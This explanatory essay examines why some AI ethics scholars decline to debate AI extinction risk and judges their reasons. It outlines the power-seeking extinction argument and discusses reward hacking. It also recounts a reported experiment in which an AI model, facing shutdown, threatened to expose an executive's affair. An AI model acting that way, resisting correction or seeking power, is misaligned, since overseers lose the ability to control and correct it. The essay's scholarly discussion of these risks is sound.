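# Refusing to debate AI extinction risk: the reasons given and how to judge them

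## The dispute and the people in it

Computer scientists, philosophers, company executives and politicians disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone, a possibility researchers call extinction risk. A broader term, existential risk, also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them. Scholars of AI ethics study present harms such as discrimination, labour exploitation and surveillance. Some of them decline to debate extinction at all, or decline to debate it as worried researchers have framed it. Many of those worried researchers work in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping highly capable AI under human control. They often reply that declining to rebut an argument amounts to conceding it.

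### The extinction argument in outline

Writers have made the case at several lengths. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a version with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six and adds a date, 2070. A version of middling length goes like this:

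1. Developers will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that confers power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Those systems may pursue goals that differ from human goals, because nobody yet knows how to set a system's goals reliably.
3. A system with such goals would resist correction, since it could not reach them once people had switched it off or altered it.
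4. The system, or many such systems together, could prevail over the people trying to stop it.
5. People who had lost control for good would probably die out.

In its strongest form, the argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Most of the theory behind it is about goals and resistance to correction. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, bases that part on two ideas from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with a very high level of intelligence, so a very intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping the final goal unchanged,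 help with nearly every final goal. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Even without any hostility to people, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it could then make no more paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes two routes for the last step, from lost control to death. AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building rival systems, or people might die as a side effect of systems pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Carlsmith stops a step earlier, at permanent disempowerment, which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself. In 2021 he put the probability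 of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. People in debates easily mistake these figures for estimates of extinction.

Anyone who disputes one of the five premises is making an object-level argument, which is about whether a claim is true rather than who makes it or why. Cappelen and colleagues sort the possible objections to these premises by how humanity survives. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If such systems are built anyway, they might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. A critic who points out that AI companies profit from talk of all-powerful machines may be right, but has not disputed any of the premises.

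### Two research communities

AI safety grew out of philosophy. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into a technical programme. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, strongly influenced the field and brought longtermism to it, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Better-known scientists also joined the cause, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook,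 and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

AI ethics came from the study of how algorithms affect society, and according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) it gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its researchers ask whose interests a system serves and who is responsible for the harm it causes. Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender and Margaret Mitchell come up repeatedly in the dispute with AI safety. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington who, TIME noted, does not consider herself an AI researcher. Mitchell used to oversee ethical AI research at Google.

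Gebru worked at Google too, until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender, Mitchell and others. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was about the risks of large language models, the text-producing programs behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and that many leaders in AI ethics thought the company had pushed her out because her findings were inconvenient for its business. The exact sequence of events was unclear at the time. Ethics researchers remembered the episode when Google executives later joined those warning of extinction.

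AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one field. They sorted by keyword, a coarse method that put 51 percent of authors with two or more papers into a mixed category. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) classed what about 3,500 papers say about the other field. They labelled 95.4 percent of the papers "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage with the substance of the tensions. But those papers mostly just don't mention the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to it, and someone who writes about bias in hiring software without mentioning superintelligence has not refused to discuss it. The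 95.4 percent figure therefore doesn't measure declared refusal, which is much rarer.

### How the quarrel became public

Most people outside the two fields first heard of it through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, and in the same paragraph asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter drew 31,810 signatures. Its first footnote listed both Carlsmith's report and the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* replied that the real harms come from people and companies deploying automated systems now.

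On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

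The center said it wanted to open up discussion. But the sentence states a priority without giving reasons for it, so anyone who wanted to dispute it had to look for the argument elsewhere. Some of the best-known people inviting the discussion also ran the companies that ethics researchers had spent years criticising.

The reaction was quick. In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That month, at the human rights conference RightsCon, Gebru questioned how much serious attention such worries deserve, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recounts. Other critics agreed to debate. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not Margaret) and Meta's Yann LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at the Munk Debates, also in June. Much of the critics' case has stayed in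 such venues, and the same paper describes extensive media coverage of it but far less attention from academics.

The laboratories did not pause, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had reached its GPT-6 series. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used one of those models to score their 3,500 papers, most of them in full text, and another to sort the arguments of 163 of the papers into themes. They also checked some papers by hand. Where their scores differed from the first model's, they read the reasons in its output and changed their minds if the reasons were good.

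### What each side says of the other

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give the fullest catalogue of the two camps' complaints about each other in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They present the camps as stereotypes that operate in public debate, and they spend most of the paper challenging those stereotypes.

People in AI ethics say that safety researchers attach probabilities to catastrophes without data, draw poor analogies with nuclear weapons, and do not explain how AI would actually cause extinction. They also object that AI safety is a narrow group, mostly affluent and highly educated white men. Bender has written that people so well placed can expect AI to harm them only after it has harmed everybody else. Some critics trace the whole AI safety programme to eugenics. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think it descends from a group of movements, including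 transhumanism and longtermism, which they call TESCREAL. Ethics researchers also believe the extinction story has diverted money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. Some complain that companies punished them for raising problems but now at least profess support for the safety agenda.

Safety researchers have fewer complaints. They say that ethics researchers dismiss the danger without sound arguments and instead use insults such as "fearmongering", "fetish" and "pseudo-religious". They think it is reckless to dismiss language models as "spicy autocorrect" when the same models might become the basis of autonomous agents. Some compare fixing only present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Safety researchers also consider the TESCREAL charge unfair, because a warning can be correct whatever else the person giving it believes.

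Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect individuals, so a few of the complaints can't be traced to a speaker. One of these is that safety people call bias and discrimination politically one-sided "pet issues". The complaint about diverted attention can at least be tested. Häggström cites an analysis of 2023 that found attention and resources for AI ethics rose after the two letters, and an experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethics problems. He grants that neither is conclusive, and too much else happened in AI that year to credit the letters with the rise.

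He also thinks the hostility is lopsided, with calls for the other side to leave the stage coming overwhelmingly from AI ethics. Häggström places himself mostly on the safety side, so his impression needs a check, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh supply one. They found that 1.48 percent of ethics papers rejected the other field's framing outright, against 0.34 percent of safety papers. That fits his impression, but it comes to roughly 26 papers against 6. (Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement and has an affiliation with Google DeepMind.)

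Journalists came to call this a schism, a word that Bender rejected as ahistorical in a post republished by OODA Loop. Bristow and colleagues find a good deal of common ground between the two sides, including distrust of technology companies and support for many of the same regulations. One root difference they identify is that safety researchers generally expect uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible to build, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This partly explains why the quarrel turns so quickly to motives. People who think the danger is close to nil need a reason other than evidence for why others talk about it, and profit or ideology is an obvious candidate. Those who think the danger is large have to explain why the critics are calm, and Häggström offers some psychological speculations about that.

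### Refusing the event, the terms or the subject

Critics answer an argument on its own terms when they accept its question, definitions and standards of evidence for the sake of discussion, and then dispute a premise or an inference. For example, a critic might grant that a very capable AI system might be built, but give reasons why we could always switch it off. Not every critic can argue this way. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the phrase "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, and a person who believes this will have trouble even with the premise that developers will build a very capable AI system.

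People use the word "refusal" for at least three different acts, illustrated here with invented examples. A sociologist who has published a long rebuttal of the extinction argument refuses an event when she turns down a televised debate because the producers want an audience vote at the end. A law professor refuses the terms of a question when he is asked at a parliamentary hearing for his probability that AI will kill everyone and declines to give one because the question treats software as the actor. He still speaks about the subject at some length, discussing who would be allowed to connect such software to a power grid. A researcher on facial recognition refuses the subject itself when she tells journalists, students and colleagues that she does not discuss extinction, in print or in private, and keeps to it.

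Scholars who refuse to debate AI extinction risk give three main reasons. The first is that debate lends standing to speculation, because audiences assume that respected people only debate ideas that deserve it. The second is that critics apparently must read a huge informal literature of blog posts and forum threads before anyone will count their criticism as informed. The third is that rebutting the argument means accepting the other side's framing, including the assumptions behind its question.

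The opposing charge is that refusing to debate concedes the argument. Häggström puts this carefully, saying it would be puzzling for ethics researchers to so consistently offer weak arguments against extinction risk, or none, if they had strong ones. The charge doesn't obviously apply to the sociologist, whose rebuttal is in print, but it applies more to the researcher who never discusses the matter. A reader who has tested this charge and the three reasons should be able to judge whether the reasons given for a particular refusal support it, and whether the refusal is any evidence about the five premises, even if no one has settled whether AI will cause extinction.

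## Establishing what was refused and why

Before judging a refusal, a reader has to make sure that one took place. A scornful remark on a podcast can pass for a refusal to debate even though nobody had asked the speaker to debate anything. Five checks sort out most cases:

1. Find the invitation: who asked, whom they asked, and what they proposed (a stage debate, an interview, a signature).
2. Take down the question in the asker's own wording. "Could AI kill everyone?" and "What should governments do about AI?" call for different answers, and a person can decline the first while answering the second at length.
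3. Read or listen to the whole answer, including anything the person conceded.
4. Look for a reason in the person's own words. If there isn't one, leave the space blank, and don't fill it with a reason from a colleague who holds similar views.
5. Look up what the person has said about extinction risk elsewhere.

A person can refuse an event only if they were invited, so the first check, whether there was an invitation, settles that question quickly. Establishing whether they refused the terms requires the exact question and their full answer. It is much harder to establish that someone refuses to discuss the subject at all, because that claim covers everything they have said, and a single interview about extinction would disprove it.

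The fourth check is easy to get wrong. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* lists Gebru among the signatories of a statement on AI harms, together with researchers from Google DeepMind. The same article quotes a working group, not Gebru, as saying that uncertain hazards "on the horizon" also deserve urgent attention. In *Media*, a list of her press appearances, Bender complains that several outlets misquoted or misrepresented her, and she regrets one interview altogether. She doesn't give these experiences as a reason for turning down a television debate, although they would be a good one.

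### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute asked readers to sign its pause letter and did not invite anyone to debate. But the letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, and the paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded on 31 March 2023. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they began by supporting a number of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had made themselves in 2021. One was for watermarking and provenance systems, which help people tell real images and text from synthetic ones.

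They objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" surrounding these proposals, which they said steered the discussion towards the risks of imagined "powerful digital minds". They were not surprised by such a letter from a longtermist organisation, but were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed it. According to DAIR, they wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

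The statement refuses the terms of the letter. It was made in public within days, and it discusses the letter's proposals, gives a reason for rejecting the letter's framing and offers a different agenda. But it is thin as a rebuttal of the extinction argument. It uses the word "imagined" to deny that developers will build very powerful AI, without giving grounds for the denial. Readers have to look for those in the writers' other work.

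### Bender's rule and the debates she has accepted

Bender's reasons come from linguistics. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, published a thought experiment, which Weil (2023) retells in *You Are Not a Parrot*, a New York Magazine profile of Bender. Two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the speakers. This works until a bear attacks the other, who asks what she can do with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

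Bender concludes that a system trained only on the form of language does not learn what the words mean. If she is right, chatbots look like a poor starting point for a machine that outperforms people at science and strategy. Her example is partly out of date, since today's chatbots readily suggest what to do about the bear, though she can still hold that they don't understand their own advice. But the extinction argument depends on what a system can do, and a system might do a great deal without understanding anything in her sense.

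Bender has defended this view in person. In July 2022 she was on a panel at a computational linguistics conference with Christopher Manning, a Stanford professor who thinks a word's meaning is simply a description of the contexts in which it appears. They argued over how children learn language and how much faces and gestures add to a conversation. Near the end they discussed why anyone should build these machines. Manning is a partner in an AI venture fund and does not want to slow development down. Bender complained of "too much effort trying to create autonomous machines" when people could be making useful tools.

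Later in the profile, Weil reports that Bender has a rule against talking with "people who won't posit my humanity as an axiom in the conversation". Weil does not connect the rule with extinction, though it makes Bender sound like someone who refuses debate. Weil reports it after describing a lecture in Toronto, a few weeks after the panel, where a man in the audience questioned why being human should matter so much morally. He wanted to separate the biological category from whatever deserves moral respect. Bender answered that anyone human is owed a certain respect for being human. Elsewhere she objects to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that he and everyone else were stochastic parrots. She thinks people who say such things lower their estimate of themselves to match what a language model can do.

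The rule therefore sets a condition on the other person, whatever the topic. Most people who fear extinction could easily meet it, since they fear the deaths of human beings. It would exclude someone who insisted that Bender herself might be only a text predictor. That challenge still bothered her three years later, when she gave it its own slide in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026).

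Bender is also willing to debate in public. On 25 March 2025 she debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. Computer History Museum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) promised the audience a chance to submit questions and vote on the winner, an unusually adversarial format for an academic event. The question was whether chatbots really understand, to which Bender's expertise is highly relevant.

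Bender has discussed extinction too. Her list of appearances includes a BBC Radio 4 programme, "AI and human extinction", broadcast two days after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement. In August 2023 she and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in Scientific American that the real threat is wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography, not an imagined potential to wipe out humanity. In January 2026 they appeared on the journalist Robert Wright's podcast. Bender also gave an interview for *The AI Doc*, which she and a colleague discuss in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (2026). She has since called the film terrible, so taking part evidently did not commit her to its framing.

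Bender has clearly been willing to discuss extinction risk. A list of her appearances can't establish whether she has ever refused to debate it with a safety researcher, because it leaves out any invitations she declined.

### Ridicule as praxis

Bender and Hanna, who is DAIR's director of research, host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which began as a live stream in August 2022 and became a podcast the following spring. They took the idea from *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy whose characters heckle bad films. The hosts pick a paper, manifesto or video that they consider hype and go through it aloud, stopping to mock it or object to it, while listeners add jokes in the chat. They call this "ridicule as praxis", praxis being an academic word for putting theory into practice, usually in politics.

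Bender has said on the show that it is meant to be cathartic. This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* (2025) gives a more strategic reason, that mockery lets people see that the technology is less impressive than its sellers say. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)* likewise presents ridicule as a way to keep technology companies' claims in check. These reasons for mocking a claim don't amount to reasons for refusing to debate it, and the hosts don't present them that way.

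They also offer arguments alongside their mockery. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the podcast always reacts to something, whereas in their book, *The AI Con*, she and Hanna had to set out the case "as a structured thing". Hanna said there was plenty more hype "to address and ridicule". So someone who knows only the podcast has heard their reactions but not their full case.

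Ridicule is an unreliable way to test whether a claim is true, because an audience that already agrees with the hosts will laugh at a joke whether or not it contains an objection. The target also isn't there to reply. Anyone using an episode as evidence has to pick out the objections and judge them apart from the jokes.

Critics sometimes mock AI safety without refusing to debate it. On 1 April 2024 Gebru, standing in for Bender, announced that the podcast was going "all in on AI safety". Hanna added that AI really was all-powerful and that the show's new name was *Mystery AI Hope Theater 3000*. Within a minute both admitted that it was an April Fool's joke. They spent the episode on a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built faster and has no patience with AI safety. The joke shows what the two think of the field, but they didn't turn down an invitation to debate or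 give a reason for refusing one.

### The episode on Senator Sanders's panel

The episode of 4 May 2026, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, contains much more argument. Bender and Hanna played clips from a panel that the US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted the week before, "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". The panel included Tegmark, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University, joined Bender and Hanna to discuss the clips. Much of their commentary contains no argument to answer. For example, they laugh at the way Tegmark uses a microphone, and Bender proposes a "citation needed" tattoo for Krueger's forehead.

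But they also raise objections that the panellists could have answered. Sanders had compared AI with nuclear weapons. Maréchal replied that nuclear weapons exist, and that nobody claims the bombs make decisions. Bender added that in arms treaties governments make promises about their own conduct, while in an AI treaty they would promise to control private companies. That is less of an obstacle than she suggests, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already requires governments to police private firms.

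Tegmark had argued that the smartest species dominates the others, using the example of zoos, where humans are outside the cages. Hanna doubted that intelligence decides who dominates whom, and Bender pointed out that viruses and bacteria can kill us. Bender is right, but her point only shows that killing people doesn't take intelligence. The extinction argument depends on a different claim, that enough intelligence would make a system very hard to stop.

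Krueger said that progress had consistently beaten expectations and that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna rejected the claim about code and questioned the evidence for progress in general. She said that a high score on SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, doesn't show that a system can do a programmer's job. Bender suspected that models had been trained on the problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI had decided in February that one version of the test was no longer useful, partly for the reason Bender gave.

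Their most useful objection concerns AI systems' resistance to being switched off. Tegmark described an experiment in which an AI system learned that an executive was about to shut it down. It found out from company email that he was having an affair and threatened to tell his wife. Maréchal asked whether this had really happened. Bender recognised the experiment as one by Anthropic and said the company had been writing "interactive fiction" with its model, Claude, which produced text to fit the story. This is a rival explanation of real evidence, and researchers could test it by making the set-up more or less like a story. But it would be less reassuring if someone connected the model to a working email account, because a threat written as fiction would still reach the executive.

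The three also refuse the terms of the panel. Maréchal complains that the speakers place all the risk in the AI itself when "the problem here is people". Hanna accuses Krueger of shifting responsibility away from whoever decides to connect such software to critical systems. *Stochastic Parrots* had made a similar point three years earlier.

The format did disadvantage the panellists. Bender joked that Krueger's forecast had moved from two years to five, then to twenty. In the clip he says it might take about five years and that he would be surprised if it took twenty, which is a fairly ordinary way to express uncertainty. Zeng had disagreed with Krueger, suggesting that a superintelligence could be deeply altruistic. If Zeng is right, the extinction argument fails, but Bender stopped his clip mid-sentence because she was tired of him. A competent moderator would have let both men clarify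 their views.

Maréchal also said that colleagues in progressive policy groups tell her they should work with people worried about extinction, because the same laws would reduce both kinds of harm. She thinks this is impossible because she believes the extinction threat is made up. That doesn't follow as stated, since a law requiring outside audits could still reduce discrimination even if half of its supporters had voted for it out of an imaginary fear. Her stronger point is about honesty, because she would have to tell her allies that a measure addresses a danger she doesn't believe in.

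Bender and Hanna, the hosts, have not softened their tone since. They introduced their 16 November 2026 episode by complaining that top Democrats were deepening their ties with "AI safety" grifters.

### The newsletter's reading list

On 17 September 2026 the podcast's newsletter published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, by Bender, Hanna and their colleague Decca Muldowney. "Doomer" is a mostly dismissive word for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. They wrote that friends, neighbours and relatives had been turning to them for an explanation, and perhaps some reassurance, and they listed things to read, watch and listen to. Nobody had proposed a debate, so the newsletter can't be counted as a refusal to debate.

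Bender and her colleagues rebut the doomers' scenarios mostly by referring readers to other texts. They quote their book's verdict that the evidence for these scenarios is "thin", or even nonexistent. That is a claim about the risk itself, and it puts the burden of proof on the people raising the alarm. The book came out in May 2025, before the 2026 reports that OpenAI models had "escaped containment", so the newsletter recommends Eryk Salvaggio's article *Models Don't Go Rogue* on those. Much of the rest of the list, including a *Wired* interview with Gebru, concerns the industry's ideology, history and politics. Only a few of the entries are relevant to whether a powerful system would resist correction.

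### What the cases contain

The table sorts the five cases by what the people in them turned down, if anything.

| Case | Was there an invitation? | What they refused | Reason in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on the pause letter, March 2023 | No, though the letter cited their paper | The terms | "Fearmongering and AI hype" steers discussion towards imagined minds |
| Bender's rule about conversation, 2023 | None mentioned | Talking with people who won't take her humanity as given | The rule itself, which is not about extinction |
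| Spoof conversion, April 2024 | No | Nothing | None |
| Episode on the Sanders panel, May 2026 | No | The terms, in the course of a rebuttal | The threat is "made up", and "the problem here is people" |
| Newsletter, September 2026 | No | Nothing; it is a rebuttal | None needed; they call the evidence "thin" |

There is no documented case of an AI ethics scholar turning down a specific debate about extinction risk and publicly explaining why. Such refusals may well happen without being recorded, because people usually decline by email and organisers rarely announce who said no. But anyone who claims that ethics researchers refuse to debate should still be able to give a specific example.

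Silence is weak evidence of a refusal to debate. *Bounty available*, a 2023 forum post, offered ethicists money for their object-level arguments, but a named scholar who never replied may not have seen the offer. Much of what AI ethics scholars write about "refusal" is also about declining to use AI products rather than declining to debate. Bender told humanities scholars in her February 2026 lecture that each refusal of AI makes the next one easier, but she was talking about teaching and research. In the same lecture, she urged them to take the initiative in framing the debate.

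Some critics have accepted invitations to appear with safety researchers. Melanie Mitchell did so for the Munk Debate. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a forum post that tabulates the speakers' positions, she addressed the question of existential risk directly, arguing that AI will remain below human level for a long time and has no will of its own. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a long-standing critic of AI companies, shared a panel with Tegmark but chose to discuss a different danger. According to Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, she explained how AI agents built into operating systems threaten privacy and security.

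Of the usual reasons for refusing to debate extinction, the one about framing has the best support in these cases, because the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, Maréchal and Hanna all objected to how others had framed the question. Hanna comes closest to the reason about legitimacy when she regrets the attention senators have given to people worried about extinction, but she is criticising the senators' choice of witnesses and doesn't say she would refuse to debate those witnesses herself. Nobody in these cases gives the amount of reading as a reason to refuse. Bender and Hanna have done some of that reading on air. In an earlier episode, *AGI* (2025), they went through *AI 2027*, a long scenario about the arrival of human-level AI, and mocked that as well.

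## Testing the claim that debate lends legitimacy

When Hanna regrets that senators listened to people worried about extinction, she relies on an idea she leaves unstated, that respectable company makes a claim look respectable. Historians and biologists have turned down debates for this reason for decades. As an argument against debating AI extinction, it needs three premises:

1. When a respected scholar shares a stage with someone, the audience concludes that competent people disagree about the question.
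2. Competent people do not disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, because they know it is not a serious possibility.
3. The false impression of disagreement does more harm than the scholar's rebuttal would do good.

If all three are true, the scholar should stay away. If one is false, she needs a different reason.

### Holocaust deniers and creationists

The historian Deborah Lipstadt begins *Denying the Holocaust* (1993) by describing how she refused to appear on a national television show with a Holocaust denier. She was willing to explain who the deniers were and what they wanted. But she thought the existence of the Holocaust was not a matter for debate, and that sharing a programme with deniers would make their antisemitism look like responsible history.

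The biologist Richard Dawkins gives a similar reason for not debating creationists, who reject evolution in favour of divine creation. In 2009 Bruce Chapman, president of the Discovery Institute, a think tank that promotes intelligent design, asked him on a radio show why he wouldn't debate Stephen Meyer, another advocate of the idea. Dawkins replied that he had never come across a form of creationism with a serious scientific case, and that debating such people gives them "a kind of respectability". Stephen C. Meyer's *Dawkins Dodges Meyer, Won’t Debate Evolution vs. Design* (2009), a post on Meyer's own website, reports this answer and calls it "weak sauce".

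Dawkins told an interviewer in 2013 that a scientist who accepts such a debate has already handed creationists their victory, since they are after "the oxygen of respectability" (The Christian Post, *Richard Dawkins Explains Why He Doesn't Debate Young Earth Creationists*, 2013). He credits the point to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Truth Challenge's *Richard Dawkins won’t debate creationists* (2012), a hostile summary of one of his essays, includes the more practical reason that creationists need the publicity and evolutionists don't.

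All three scholars answered their opponents elsewhere. Lipstadt wrote a book about the deniers. When one of them, David Irving, sued her for libel over it, her lawyers and several historians refuted his claims in a London court, and she won in 2000. Gould testified against creationism in an Arkansas court in 1981. Dawkins published *The Greatest Show on Earth*, a long account of the evidence for evolution, the same year he rebuffed Meyer. Because they still addressed the subject after refusing events, their example doesn't support a scholar who won't discuss extinction in any setting.

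They were also dealing with questions that had already been settled. Documents, witnesses and the camps themselves show that the Holocaust happened, and fossils and genes show that species evolved. Extinction caused by AI would be a future event, so people can argue about it only from theory, experiments on existing systems and analogy. The worry may still be mistaken, but it is odd to call someone a denier when there is no established fact to deny.

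### What an audience learns from an invitation

The philosopher Neil Levy has given the most careful defence of the idea that a platform lends credibility. *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (Levy 2019) discusses no-platforming, the practice of keeping speakers out of a public debate because others find their views dangerous or unacceptable. Levy distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on whether a claim is true, from higher-order evidence, which is about how somebody came to believe the claim and therefore how far to trust their judgement.

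One of his examples is a person who finds the case for booking a flight to Las Vegas very persuasive, then remembers that they are drunk. Being drunk is a good reason to wait until morning, even though it has no bearing on whether the trip is a good idea. In another example, two friends split a restaurant bill and arrive at £34 and £36. They are equally good at arithmetic and at least one of them has made a mistake, so each should become less confident and add it up again.

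According to Levy, an invitation to speak is also higher-order evidence, because someone chose this person over other possible speakers. The evidence is stronger when the venue is prestigious and selective. Speaking from a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner earns a speaker no credibility, because anyone can do it. *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary claiming that root-canal treatment causes cancer, gained a little credibility from being on Netflix that it would not have gained from YouTube, where anyone can upload a video.

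Rebuttal doesn't remove this kind of evidence. Suppose a university invites a climate-change sceptic to speak and an audience member refutes her talk. The invitation is still evidence that she is credible. Learning that she had made a big donation or was the dean's cousin would do more to weaken that evidence. Levy therefore thinks that personal attacks, though usually a poor answer to an argument, can be an appropriate answer to the credibility that comes with a platform. In a longer article, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019), he calls the risk of creating misleading evidence of this kind a "powerful consideration" in favour of no-platforming some speakers.

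Critics often point out that technology executives profit from talk of all-powerful machines. This doesn't address the extinction argument itself, but it gives audiences a reason to discount the executives' standing, which is fair if the executives were relying on it. The objection is weaker against Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI.

Levy's critics think he overrates the signal. Veber (2021), in *The Epistemology of No Platforming*, recalls that in 2002 a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited Gene Ray, the self-proclaimed wisest man on Earth, to explain his Time Cube theory. The invitation was a prank, and anyone who looks up the theory will stop being impressed by the venue. Universities also invite celebrities just to fill the hall. A host can cancel the implied endorsement by saying publicly that the speaker is there so students can practise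 finding the errors. Veber adds that exclusion can help a speaker, since flat-earthers treat it as proof that they are right.

In the comments under his essay, Levy accepts that there is a risk either way. He says that whether inclusion or exclusion confers more legitimacy is partly an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from issue to issue. Veber's remedy depends on the audience hearing the host's explanation. Students in a lecture hall will probably hear it, but someone who watches a two-minute clip probably won't.

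Levy is also writing about hosts, and a scholar who is invited to debate is not the host. If she declines, the organiser will often find somebody else, and the other speaker keeps the prestige of the venue. She can withhold only the credibility that her own willingness to appear would give him. A little-known creationist would gain a lot from a photograph with Dawkins, but Bengio already has a Turing Award and would gain very little from a photograph with anyone. Peters and Nottelmann (2021) note in *Weighing the costs* that an invitation may add less credibility when people already trust the speaker. Sharing a stage therefore lends credibility mostly to people who have no standing of their own, so the worry about legitimacy is stronger when the opponent is known only for posts on a forum.

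### Whether competent people have settled the question

Levy's argument only covers speakers whose views "we know to be false". The philosopher Jeremy Fantl has examined what such knowledge permits. In Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he summarises a book in which he defends a limited right to be closed-minded. To be open-minded towards an argument, on his definition, you have to be willing to lower your confidence if you spend time on it, find every step compelling and can't locate a flaw. Fantl thinks you sometimes shouldn't be willing to do that, and he argues for it in three steps:

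1. You can know that something is true, even something controversial, while facing an argument against it that you are unable to fault.
2. When you know something, you should do whatever it gives you decisive reason to do.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to let it persuade you.

The philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. Most people can't say what is wrong with his arguments, and they are right to go on believing in motion. Fantl extends this to live controversies such as vaccination and who killed President Kennedy. If Fantl is right, a safety researcher can't defeat a critic just by complaining that she hasn't engaged with the argument. The researcher also has to show that she doesn't know what she says she knows.

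This permission applies only to people who actually know, but people who merely feel certain will use it too. Fantl compares it to the rule that you can serve a dish without peanuts to a guest with a peanut allergy. The rule is true, but following it can kill the guest if you are wrong about the dish. He also accepts that an amateur may no longer know something once she learns that an expert could find no flaw in the argument against it.

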